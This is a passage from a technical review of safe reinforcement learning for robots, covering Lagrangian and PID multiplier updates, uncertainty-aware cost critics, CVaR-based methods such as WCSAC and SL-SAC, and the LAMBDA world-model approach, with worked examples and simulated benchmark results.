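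One remedy is to update λ from the measured cost of whole episodes, as the OmniSafe library does. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) does the same and proves that the measured cost, averaged over all updates, cannot stay above the budget indefinitely unless λ reaches its upper limit. This guarantee has the same weakness as weak regret, since low-cost episodes can cancel high-cost ones.

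Measured costs also don't show which action to avoid, so the actor still needs a critic. Simsir and colleagues train one to predict how soon the next violation will come, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (now). With a discount of 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur in ten steps has a value of 0.90. The scale limits the size of prediction errors, whereas an ordinary cost critic can even predict a negative cost.

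### PID control of the multiplier

Even with perfect predictions, λ would tend to oscillate, because it adds up past errors and so lags behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues derive this from a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr. Let *x* be the policy's parameters, *f*(*x*) the negative of its reward and *g*(*x*) its cost minus the budget. In continuous time, the Lagrangian method follows

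$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the policy towards the budget, and *A* acts as friction. If there is too little friction, the policy swings back and forth past the budget.

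The remedy is to let λ respond to the change in cost as well, so that its rate of change becomes α*g* + βġ. The friction is then *A* + β∇*g*∇*g*ᵀ, and the added part can never be negative. In practice, the algorithm calculates λ from three terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the latest cost minus the budget, *I* is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The constants *K* set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative (PID) terms. Setting *K*<sub>P</sub> and *K*<sub>D</sub> to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian update.

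For example, take a budget of 25, *K*<sub>I</sub> and *K*<sub>P</sub> of 0.01, and a cost that falls from 60 to 20:

| Measured cost | λ with the integral term only | λ with the proportional term added |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With the integral term alone, the penalty is heavier at a cost of 20 than it was at 60. Adding the proportional term makes the penalty heaviest at the start, when the policy is furthest over budget. The derivative term can raise the penalty even before any episode has exceeded the budget. If cost rises from 5 to 20 and *K*<sub>D</sub> is also 0.01, λ goes from zero to 0.10.

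Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO in Safety Gym. For the Doggo robot on a button-pressing task, the proportional term damped the oscillations at budgets from 50 to 200. A much larger *K*<sub>I</sub> removed them too, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. On all four tasks they examined, the proportional term also lowered the total cost above the budget during training, as long as *K*<sub>I</sub> was below 0.1.

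Results with SAC are less convincing. In the simulated tests of Liu, Zhang and Cong, replacing SAC-Lagrangian's λ update with PID control lowered the final evaluation cost on four of the eight tasks and raised it on the other four. The cost fell from 195.3 to 3.0 on Half-cheetah but rose from 17.1 to 34.1 on Hopper. A better rule for λ does not correct the cost critic, which still guides the actor's choice of actions.

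The three constants are also hard to choose. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that good values for one task rarely suit another. Its method continuously estimates the disturbances that push the cost away from its target and compensates for them in λ. PID control is a special case of this method. In simulation, it lowered the violation rate by 74% in the best case.

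Their method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the budget. This prevents abrupt changes in λ but by design allows some early violations, which would still count on a physical robot.

### CAL and its margin for uncertainty

The conservative augmented Lagrangian method (CAL), which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to correct the critic and steady λ together. It builds on SAC and trains four or six cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. Where the data settle the matter, the critics should agree. Where they do not, CAL adds a margin to the average prediction:

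$$\hat{Q}_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, \hat{Q}_c^{\,i}(s,a) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\, \hat{Q}_c^{\,i}(s,a)$$

The superscript stands for upper confidence bound, and std is the standard deviation across the critics. Suppose four critics predict 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 for one action, and 0.8, 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8 for another. The average is 2.3 in both cases. With *k* = 0.5, CAL's usual setting, the estimates are 2.41 and 2.86, so only the second action is over the converted budget of 2.5. With *k* = 2, both actions are over the budget.

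CAL steadies λ with the augmented Lagrangian, a technique from 1969 that adds a quadratic penalty to the usual one. The actor maximises

$$\hat{Q}_r - \lambda\big(\hat{Q}_c^{\text{UCB}} - d_\gamma\big) - \frac{w}{2}\big(\hat{Q}_c^{\text{UCB}} - d_\gamma\big)^2$$

with each *Q* averaged over a batch. The weight *w* appears as *c* in the paper. In effect, the actor trains with an adjusted multiplier:

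$$\tilde{\lambda} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + w\,(\hat{Q}_c^{\text{UCB}} - d_\gamma)\big)$$

If λ is 0.5, *w* is 10 and the budget is 2.5, an estimate of 2.7 raises the adjusted multiplier to 2.5 at once. An estimate of 2.45 lowers it to zero, and the actor then maximizes reward alone. The ordinary λ would need many updates to change this much.

This works much like the proportional term in PID control. Stooke and colleagues show that the quadratic penalty adds the same kind of friction, along with a second term that can reduce it in some directions. Wu and colleagues prove that with a large enough *w*, the policy and λ change more and more slowly once they are near a local optimum.

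Wu and colleagues expect the two parts of CAL to help each other. Once the policy stabilises, it keeps collecting data from the same region, so the critics' estimates come to agree there and the margin shrinks. In their simulated tests, the disagreement between critics fell towards zero, and the cost estimate, which had started too high on the Hopper task, approached the true cost. On a harder task, where a Point robot has to press buttons, the estimate did not start too high, even with the margin. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of costs in that task. Critics trained on data without collisions can agree on a wrong estimate.

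The paper reports the cost of training episodes separately from that of test episodes, which few studies at the time did as clearly. Box plots for successive periods of training show that, with CAL, the cost varied less and moved closer to the budget as training went on. Critics with a margin but no quadratic penalty led to more violations and larger swings in cost, even when *k* was much larger. The plots for the running tasks do not show the number of violations, because the cost in those tasks was the robot's speed.

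Wu and colleagues also removed each part in turn. With *k* = 0, which leaves the plain average of the critics, the policy committed far more violations, and on two button-pressing tasks it never settled within its budget. With *w* = 0, cost and reward oscillated severely. Setting either value too high reduced the reward, because a large *k* rules out policies that are safe and a large *w* makes the robot slow to try anything near the limit.

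CAL usually makes 20 updates per real step. Giving the off-policy baselines as many updates increased their reward but did not help them satisfy the constraint any better.

### Corrections after CAL

CAL's settings do not work for every kind of cost. Li and colleagues found that when the cost was 0 or 1 at each step, CAL's usual number of updates quickly made the policy too cautious to earn much reward. They therefore ran CAL with one update per step. In their simulated navigation tests, all the earlier off-policy methods were either too cautious or unstable in their cost predictions.

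COX-Q has several critics that each predict a range of possible outcomes. For running tasks, it discards the lowest predictions of cost before averaging the rest. For navigation, where costs are rare, discarding too many predictions can hinder learning, so COX-Q keeps them all and trains the actor on a cautious estimate of cost. The gap between predicted and true cost shrank towards zero during training.

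While the robot gathers data, COX-Q also shifts the actor's action in a direction predicted to increase reward, but only while the predicted cost stays within the budget. If the predicted cost is 2.0, the budget is 2.5 and each unit of shift adds 0.25, the largest allowed shift is two units. On running tasks, this kept the cost of training episodes near or below the budget, especially in the middle and later parts of training. It made little difference on navigation tasks, because early cost predictions were too low and the limit based on them allowed shifts that were too large.

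Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost only to states that resemble them. It increases this extra cost when the critic's predictions fall below the measured costs and reduces it when they are too high. In a simulated comparison, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. Raising the cost estimates does not make a robot safer unless they also show which of two actions is more dangerous. MICE was tested with on-policy methods, and it can't recognise a danger until the robot has encountered one.

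Some recent methods use simpler corrections. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of SAC with two cost critics, which guard against underestimating risk just as two reward critics guard against overestimating reward. This version also uses a quadratic penalty and a separate multiplier for each state.

### SGPC and the reward lost to caution

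SAC-SGPC, the method of Liu, Zhang and Cong, trains the actor towards a safer action close to the one it proposes. To find such an action, the method generates 15 small random changes for running tasks or 63 for navigation, adds the option of no change, and selects the change Δ*a* with the lowest score:

$$0.1\,\lVert \Delta a \rVert_1 + \max\big(0,\; Q_c(s, a + \Delta a) - \hat{g} - d\big)$$

The first term is a small penalty for moving away from the original action, and the second is the predicted excess over the budget *d*. If the original action exceeds the budget by 1.0, and a change of size 0.2 would reduce the excess to 0.4, the scores are 1.0 and 0.42, so the method selects the change. SGPC uses the guiding action only during training, so it cannot stop the robot from carrying out a dangerous action.

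The term ĝ corrects the critic's bias. It is the critic's average prediction minus the average discounted cost of recent episodes, so if the critic predicts 2 on average and the measured average is 3, every prediction goes up by 1. Liu, Zhang and Cong call this a heuristic, because the two averages come from different states and cover different lengths of time. It also shifts the predictions for all actions equally, so it cannot correct an error specific to one action.

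Selecting the lowest of many noisy scores could bring back the original bias, since more candidates offer more chances to find a prediction that is too low. The tests neither confirm nor rule this out. On the Hopper task, SAC-SGPC's final cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. These costs show no clear trend, but with 64 candidates the policy went well over its budget of 25.

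With the standard settings, the final costs were low. On the Half-cheetah task, SAC-SGPC had a cost of 0.0 in every test episode, while SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 195.3. The comparison with two on-policy methods, CPO and CUP, used the same number of training steps, 1 million for the first four tasks in the table and 3 million for the others. CPO restricts each policy change to a small step that should satisfy the constraint, and CUP improves the policy first and then moves it back towards the constraint. Each table entry gives the reward and cost per episode, averaged over 500 simulated test episodes after training.

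| Simulated task | CPO | CUP | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2,369 / 35.2 | 2,164 / 51.5 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,802 / 30.4 | 1,727 / 17.8 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,105 / 61.1 | 1,386 / 10.9 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,520 / 44.9 | 2,136 / 119.4 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,393 / 1.7 | 3,966 / 13.8 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
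| Point robot, goals | 7.1 / 19.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| Car robot, goals | 12.1 / 29.6 | 17.2 / 11.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 12.0 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 24.4 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

CPO ended over budget on six tasks, CUP on two and SAC-SGPC on none. SAC-SGPC also earned the most reward on every task except Hopper. On several tasks, though, CPO and CUP were still improving when training stopped, so the table shows only what they achieve with few steps. The figures also exclude violations during training.

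SAC-SGPC's caution sometimes reduced its reward. On the Half-cheetah task, it earned 20% less than SAC-Lagrangian, although SAC-Lagrangian was far over budget there. On the Car and button tasks, SAC-Lagrangian was over budget by less than 2 violations per episode, and SAC-SGPC earned 9% and 10% less, respectively, with about half the cost. On other tasks SAC-SGPC earned more than SAC-Lagrangian, including more than twice as much on the Ant task.

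SAC-SGPC's loss of reward is clearest where another method also kept to the budget. On the Point robot's goal task, with the budget lowered to 15, SAC-SGPC averaged 4.1 violations and a reward of 19.4, while TD3 with PID control averaged 11.5 violations and a reward of 24.4. However, SAC-SGPC's reward varied widely between test episodes.

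## Limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average

The corrections described so far aim to estimate average cost accurately, but even a policy that truly meets an average budget can have disastrous episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 violations per episode that has none in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average is 10, so the ordinary Lagrange multiplier λ would fall just as fast as for a policy with 10 violations in every episode.

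A policy can keep its average cost below the limit and still exceed the limit in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an episode has two steps, each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves with a probability of 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but 81% of its episodes have a cost of 2.

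### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction *p* of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_p(C) = \frac{1}{p}\int_{1-p}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here *C* is the cost of an episode, and *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*u*) is the cost that a fraction *u* of episodes does not exceed. Averaging the ten highest costs from 100 test episodes gives an estimate of CVaR for the worst tenth. In the first example this gives 100. With *p* = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and it never decreases as *p* shrinks, so a limit on CVaR is at least as strict as the same limit on the average.

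Individual episodes can still exceed a CVaR limit. If nine of the ten worst episodes have 20 violations each and the tenth has 70, their average is 25, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25. CVaR also does not measure the total number of violations. A thousand episodes with an average of 10 contain 10,000 violations whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a hundred episodes, so limiting the tail reduces the total only if it also lowers the average.

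### WCSAC with a Gaussian critic

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), the method that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, is SAC-Lagrangian with CVaR in place of expected cost. It keeps the usual cost critic *Q*<sub>c</sub>, which predicts the mean of the future cost, and adds a second network *V*<sub>c</sub>, which predicts its variance. The variance has a Bellman equation of its own. If the state and action determine the immediate cost, it simplifies to

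$$V_c(s,a) = \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_c(s',a')\big] + \text{Var}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the spread that remains after the next step, and the second comes from not knowing what the next step will be. Suppose a robot turns a corner and is equally likely to find an empty corridor, with a future cost of 0, or a crowded one, with a future cost of 20. If nothing after that is random, the predicted costs have a variance of 100, so the standard deviation at the corner is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the one this equation gives.

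WCSAC then treats future cost as a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, for which CVaR has a closed formula:

$$\Gamma(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)}{p}\,\sqrt{V_c(s,a)}$$

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse normal distribution function, gives the point below which a fraction *p* of the curve lies. For the worst tenth, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.1) is −1.28 and the curve's height there is 0.1755, so the factor in front of the standard deviation is 1.755. With a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10,

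$$\Gamma = 15 + 1.755 \times 10 \approx 32.6$$

A policy with these figures meets a budget of 25 on average but exceeds it in the tail. For the worst half of outcomes, the factor is 0.80 and CVaR is 23.0, within the budget.

Some papers print the formula without the inverse, which changes the result. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) introduced the Gaussian critic and applied it to the lower tail of reward in simulated driving. It gives the factor as φ(*p*)/Φ(*p*), which would put CVaR at 22.4 in this example, safely within the budget. *GIN* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a later driving paper, gives φ(Φ(*p*))/*p*, which would put it at 49.5.

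CVaR enters the algorithm in two places. The actor's loss contains λΓ instead of λ*Q*<sub>c</sub>, which also penalises actions with unpredictable consequences, and the multiplier follows

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{\Gamma} - d_\gamma)\big)$$

where Γ̄ is the average of Γ over a batch and *d*<sub>γ</sub> is the discounted budget. Leaving the discounting aside, SAC-Lagrangian would lower λ by 10η in the worked example, while WCSAC would raise it by 7.6η. Formally, the limit applies in every state that the robot visits, but as in SAC-Lagrangian, a single λ enforces it only on average.

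Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in Safety Gym with a Point robot that must reach a goal without entering hazard zones. Training lasted 3 million steps with a budget of 15 and three repetitions. During training, versions that limited a smaller part of the tail had fewer violations, both in a fixed layout with one hazard and in layouts that changed every episode. The version for the worst 90% behaved much like SAC-Lagrangian. The paper plots these training costs but gives no totals.

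The final policies, which they tested in 300 episodes of the fixed layout, differed sharply:

| Method | Average cost | Cost in worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its budget, but nearly all of its violations fell in the worst tenth of episodes, where it did much worse than unconstrained SAC. Only the strictest version of WCSAC kept cost in the worst tenth within 15, and it had the lowest reward. Chance may have widened these gaps, because the worst tenth is only 30 episodes, which could all have come from one bad training run out of three. A limit on the worst 90% is also almost the same as a limit on the average, so it can hardly explain a fall in average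 cost from 14.3 to 4.2.

### The quantile version

Episode costs seldom follow a Gaussian distribution. In many tasks, most episodes have a low cost and a few have a very high one, for instance because the robot gets stuck in a hazard zone. The policy with 90 episodes at 0 and ten at 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Even with these correct inputs, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 10 + 1.755 × 30 ≈ 63 for the worst tenth, while the true value is 100. WCSAC would therefore accept this policy at a budget of 70.

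In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced the two Gaussian networks with one that learns the shape of the distribution. Given a state, an action and a fraction *u*, it predicts a quantile, the value that the future cost will stay below with probability *u*. For *u* = 0.9, the training loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up until about 90% of outcomes lie below it. To estimate CVaR for the worst tenth, the algorithm averages the predictions for several fractions drawn between 0.9 and 1.

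In one toy problem, a simulated spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. In one variant, unsuccessful spies have to retire early, which gives the distribution of total cost two peaks. With a limit on the worst tenth of outcomes, the Gaussian version exceeded the limit in this variant, while the quantile version stayed within it. Both versions stayed within the limit when the costs were close to a bell curve.

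The Safety Gym tests used ten repetitions and 4.5 million training steps on each of the two harder tasks, with a budget of 25. Each table entry gives the average cost, the cost in the worst half of episodes and the reward, measured over 1,000 test episodes after training.

| Method | Point robot, goals | Car robot, buttons |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5 / 30.1 / 17.8 | 26.2 / 35.1 / 0.5 |
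| SAC-Lagrangian | 40.4 / 61.2 / 23.1 | 65.0 / 80.9 / 11.5 |
| Gaussian WCSAC, worst half | 37.2 / 38.3 / 19.5 | 58.5 / 63.0 / 7.1 |
| Quantile WCSAC, average | 23.4 / 28.7 / 15.5 | 24.0 / 32.3 / 1.4 |
| Quantile WCSAC, worst half | 20.8 / 22.6 / 9.2 | 16.0 / 20.1 / 0.6 |

The method in the fourth row limits only the average cost, as SAC-Lagrangian does, yet its average cost is far lower. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a critic that predicts cost better, and less from limiting the worst outcomes. The Gaussian version limited the worst half of outcomes and still ended well over budget. On the button task, safety greatly reduced reward, and both quantile versions earned almost none.

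The training curves suggest why the Gaussian version failed. Its multiplier λ soon settled at a low value while the policy was still over budget, and the policy then stopped getting safer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the critic wrongly estimated that the policy was safe. With the quantile critic, λ swung widely at first, but the policy ended within the budget. They acknowledge that their method cannot ensure safety during training and say they focus on the final policy.

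### Randomness is not ignorance

The spread of outcomes predicted by WCSAC's critic describes randomness in the world and in the policy's own actions (aleatoric uncertainty), not what the learner has yet to find out (epistemic uncertainty). It therefore does not reliably make a robot cautious in unfamiliar places. If a robot has crossed a slippery floor ten thousand times, the predicted spread there should still be wide, because the outcome really does vary. In a room the robot has never entered, the predicted spread may be wide or narrow, because the networks have no data from that room.

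Early in training, this can remove all the protection. As long as the replay buffer contains no collisions, the mean critic learns to predict zero cost everywhere. The predicted costs of possible next steps are then all the same, so the variance equation also gives zero. CVaR is then zero for any *p*, and limiting the worst tenth is no more cautious than limiting the average. Yoo and colleagues raise the related objection that when costs are sparse, the predicted variance shrinks and CVaR moves close to the mean, even though rare events may pose the greatest danger. They add artificial costs based on the predicted paths of nearby vehicles, so that the critic can learn from more than collisions.

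Disagreement between several critics, which CAL uses, is a more direct sign of epistemic uncertainty. Yang and colleagues mention this kind of uncertainty as a possible route to safer training, but neither version of WCSAC uses it.

### A multiplier driven by measured episodes

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, object that WCSAC's multiplier depends on the critic's own estimate of the tail, which may be too low early in training. Their method, SL-SAC, keeps a quantile critic for the actor but, like the OmniSafe library, updates λ from the measured costs of completed episodes. It uses the CVaR of these costs instead of their average:

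$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{CVaR}_p[\text{recent episodes}] - d)\big)$$

Suppose five recent episodes had no violations and five had 40 each. The average is 20, so with a budget of 25 an ordinary update would lower λ by 5η. SL-SAC uses the average of the worst half, which is 40, so it would raise λ by 15η.

Keswani and colleagues prove that if the quantiles predicted by the critic that guides the actor have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in CVaR over the worst fraction *p* of outcomes is at most δ/√*p*. This bound is 1.4δ for the worst half, which they use in their experiments, and 3.2δ for the worst tenth, so a stricter limit needs a more accurate critic.

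SL-SAC also trains three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to their weight updates. This technique, called Langevin dynamics, is meant to keep the critics from converging to solutions that generalise poorly.

Keswani and colleagues compared SL-SAC with five off-policy methods on ten simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost budget of 25 and five repetitions. When evaluated after training, SL-SAC stayed within the budget on all ten tasks and had the lowest average cost on seven, tying with the quantile version of WCSAC on one of them. On the Walker task, its cost was 5.1, against 29.1 for WCSAC. WCSAC had a lower cost than SL-SAC on three navigation tasks, including the Point robot's goal task (3.2 against 16.9), but earned less reward on all three.

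These results do not settle the objection, because Keswani and colleagues' main comparison reports average cost, which does not show whether SL-SAC controls the tail. SL-SAC also differs from WCSAC in its reward critics. The ablation tests vary those critics, the cost critic's optimiser and the tail fraction, but not the source of the multiplier's signal, so they do not isolate its effect. The new rule also does not help at the start of training, because λ stays fixed for the first 100,000 steps. At 50 steps a second, a robot would move for more than half an hour before a measured violation could raise the penalty.

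### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming ask which policies are unsafe in their worst episodes and whether training can correct this without sacrificing task performance. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes in simulation and called it tail-safe if its ten worst episodes averaged no more than 25 violations. The study therefore does not compare violations during training.

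They first tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks. No method was tail-safe on any task, and the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But the paper's title describes only one of these nine results. CPO on the Point robot's goal task was within budget on average, at 19, while its worst tenth averaged 139. In the other eight results, the average was over budget too.

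Stronger constraints did not help. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds in 38 training runs on two tasks, including a multiplier driven by the measured tail, with and without a quantile critic. As the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. This counts against the central idea of SL-SAC, at least on tasks crowded with hazards, though the test was hard. In one group of runs, the multiplier used only the ten latest episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode. Each configuration also ran only once.

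OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC) has three quantile cost critics and penalises the worst quarter of predicted outcomes. While gathering data, it shifts each action slightly towards what looks best under optimistic estimates of reward and cost. When the critics' cost estimates differ, it therefore leans towards the lower ones. This is harmless in a simulator but could add collisions on a real robot.

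Tetteh and Fleming compared OQ-SAC with the Gaussian version of WCSAC, set to limit cost in the worst tenth of outcomes, on four running tasks with a speed limit. Each entry gives the reward and the average cost of the worst tenth.

| Simulated task | OQ-SAC | WCSAC with λ fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker | 1,617 / 10.7 | 481 / 34.3 |
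| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,016 / 179.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker. WCSAC achieved this only on Half-cheetah and Ant, and it failed to learn the Ant task.

This is a weak test of WCSAC, because the published method adjusts λ during training and this version could not. On Hopper, the penalty stayed at 5 however far the policy went over budget. Tetteh and Fleming also used a fixed multiplier for OQ-SAC, but they set it separately for each task, at values from 20 to 30. They chose fixed values after a single Ant run in which OQ-SAC with an adaptive multiplier ended with a reward of −628. Keswani and colleagues' results suggest that the setup matters a great deal. Their WCSAC, with a quantile critic and an adaptive multiplier, earned a reward of 2,846 on Ant with an average cost of 10.6.

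Training may not need CVaR on these tasks, based on the study's other tests. When Tetteh and Fleming made OQ-SAC penalise the average predicted cost instead of the worst quarter, it remained tail-safe in every run on Half-cheetah and Hopper, and it earned more reward on Hopper. Lowering SAC-Lagrangian's average budget, which is much simpler than learning a distribution, also made it tail-safe on both tasks. Tetteh and Fleming used budgets of 10 for Half-cheetah and 5 for Hopper, but ran each setting only once.

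On four navigation tasks, by contrast, neither OQ-SAC nor the two Lagrangian methods in the comparison were tail-safe. Tetteh and Fleming argue that this is because the tail can be controlled only if the policy can often finish an episode both safely and with a high reward. A running robot can do this by staying just under the speed limit. Among dense hazards, the safe episodes mostly earned little reward or were too rare.

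To examine this, they trained OQ-SAC on the Point robot's goal task with different numbers of hazards, using one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, reward stayed near 27, while the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, reward fell to 7 and the worst tenth averaged 397 violations. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern. The robot earned no reward, and although 94% of its episodes were within the budget, the worst tenth averaged 116 violations.

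## LAMBDA: learning inside an uncertain world model

LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent), which As and colleagues published in 2022, handles uncertainty more directly than WCSAC does. It trains a world model on the robot's data, draws several plausible versions of that model and plans for the highest cost that any of them predicts. The policy learns from simulated collisions inside these models.

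The models still have to learn what a collision is. LAMBDA starts with data from random actions or an existing dataset, and it learns to predict cost from steps on which a robot actually incurred it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which presents a method called SPOWL, points out that learning an accurate model requires visiting states that may be unsafe, while avoiding every violation would require knowing all the hazards in advance. A world model can therefore reduce the number of real collisions during learning, but it cannot eliminate them without outside knowledge.

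### The recurrent state-space model

In LAMBDA's tests, the policy receives only a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels from the robot's own viewpoint. One image does not show what is behind the robot or how fast it is moving, so the policy needs some form of memory. The recurrent state-space model, which dates from 2019, condenses all images and actions so far into a list of numbers, the latent state *s*. It works with two rules for updating that state:

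$$\text{encode:}\;\; s_t \sim q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad\quad \text{predict:}\;\; s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The encoder computes the latent state using the latest image *o*<sub>t</sub>. The predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the action, without an image. Other networks compute the reward and the cost from the latent state. During training, the predictor learns to match the state that the encoder computes once the real image arrives. The trained model can then run without images by using each predicted state as input for the next prediction. Researchers call these steps imagined.

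LAMBDA's cost network predicts the probability of a violation. As the policy becomes safer, violations become rare in the data, and a network that always predicted zero would nearly always be right. LAMBDA therefore gives unsafe steps more weight in the training loss.

A latent state can also contain enough information for the task but too little for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a vase behind the robot does not affect the reward for driving forward, but the robot could hit it when reversing.

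### Model exploitation and posterior sampling

A policy that trains in a learned model also trains on the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot fits between two pillars, the policy learns to drive between them, because the imagined route is short and has zero cost. This is called model exploitation, and it is similar to an actor choosing actions whose cost a critic underestimates. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports an example from simulated robot control. Without a penalty for model uncertainty, the policy got more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A heavier penalty lowered the imagined reward and brought it closer to the reward the policy got in the simulator.

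LAMBDA guards against exploitation by using more than one model. Many settings of a network's weights fit the recorded data about equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. The posterior distribution describes how probable each setting is given the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of this size, so LAMBDA approximates it with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian).

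SWAG uses the changes in a model's weights during training. It records the weights every 200 updates, calculates their mean and spread, and draws new weights from a bell curve with that mean and spread. If a weight was 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 at three recordings, its standard deviation is 0.2 and most draws fall between 0.6 and 1.4. The more common alternative is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately from different starting weights. SWAG needs less memory and computing time, which is why As and colleagues preferred it. But all its samples come from a single training run, so they may share mistakes that separately trained models would not.

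### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

LAMBDA draws five models θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>5</sub> and runs the same policy in each of them from the same starting state. It keeps the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, which often come from different models:

$$\hat{J}_r = \max_{j=1,\dots,5} J_r(\pi, \theta_j), \qquad \hat{J}_c = \max_{j=1,\dots,5} J_c(\pi, \theta_j)$$

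The table shows a hypothetical example with a converted budget of 2.5. One policy takes a familiar route, and the other takes a route the robot has rarely tried. Each entry gives the estimated reward and cost.

| Model | Familiar route | Unfamiliar route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 2.3 | 10 / 1.8 |
| 2 | 12 / 2.4 | 12 / 2.1 |
| 3 | 11 / 2.3 | 9 / 2.0 |
| 4 | 12 / 2.2 | 14 / 1.6 |
| 5 | 13 / 2.3 | 11 / 3.0 |
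| Average of the five | 12.0 / 2.3 | 11.2 / 2.1 |
| LAMBDA's estimate | 13 / 2.4 | 14 / 3.0 |

Judged by the averages, both routes are within the budget and the familiar one has the higher reward, so the robot would have no reason to test model 4's prediction for the unfamiliar one. LAMBDA's optimistic reward estimate of 14 makes the unfamiliar route attractive. But its pessimistic cost estimate of 3.0 is over the budget, so the multiplier λ rises and pushes the policy towards versions of the route that are within the budget in model 5 as well. If later data rule out model 5, the highest cost estimate falls to 2.1, which is within the budget, and the policy can use the route.

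LAMBDA draws five new models for every update. If one plausible model in ten predicts a crash, there is a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that none of the five does, so the crash would affect only about four updates in ten. But if no plausible model predicts it, because the robot has never experienced anything like it, using the highest of the five cost estimates is no more cautious than using the average.

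### One training cycle

After each real episode, LAMBDA makes 100 updates. Each one has five steps:

1. The algorithm draws 32 sequences of 50 steps from the replay buffer and fits the world model to them.
2. The encoder turns the images in these sequences into 1,600 latent states.
3. From every one of these states, each of the five sampled models continues for 15 imagined steps, with the policy choosing the actions.
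4. Critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow after the imagined steps, and the algorithm selects the highest estimates among the five models.
5. The critics, the policy and λ change accordingly.

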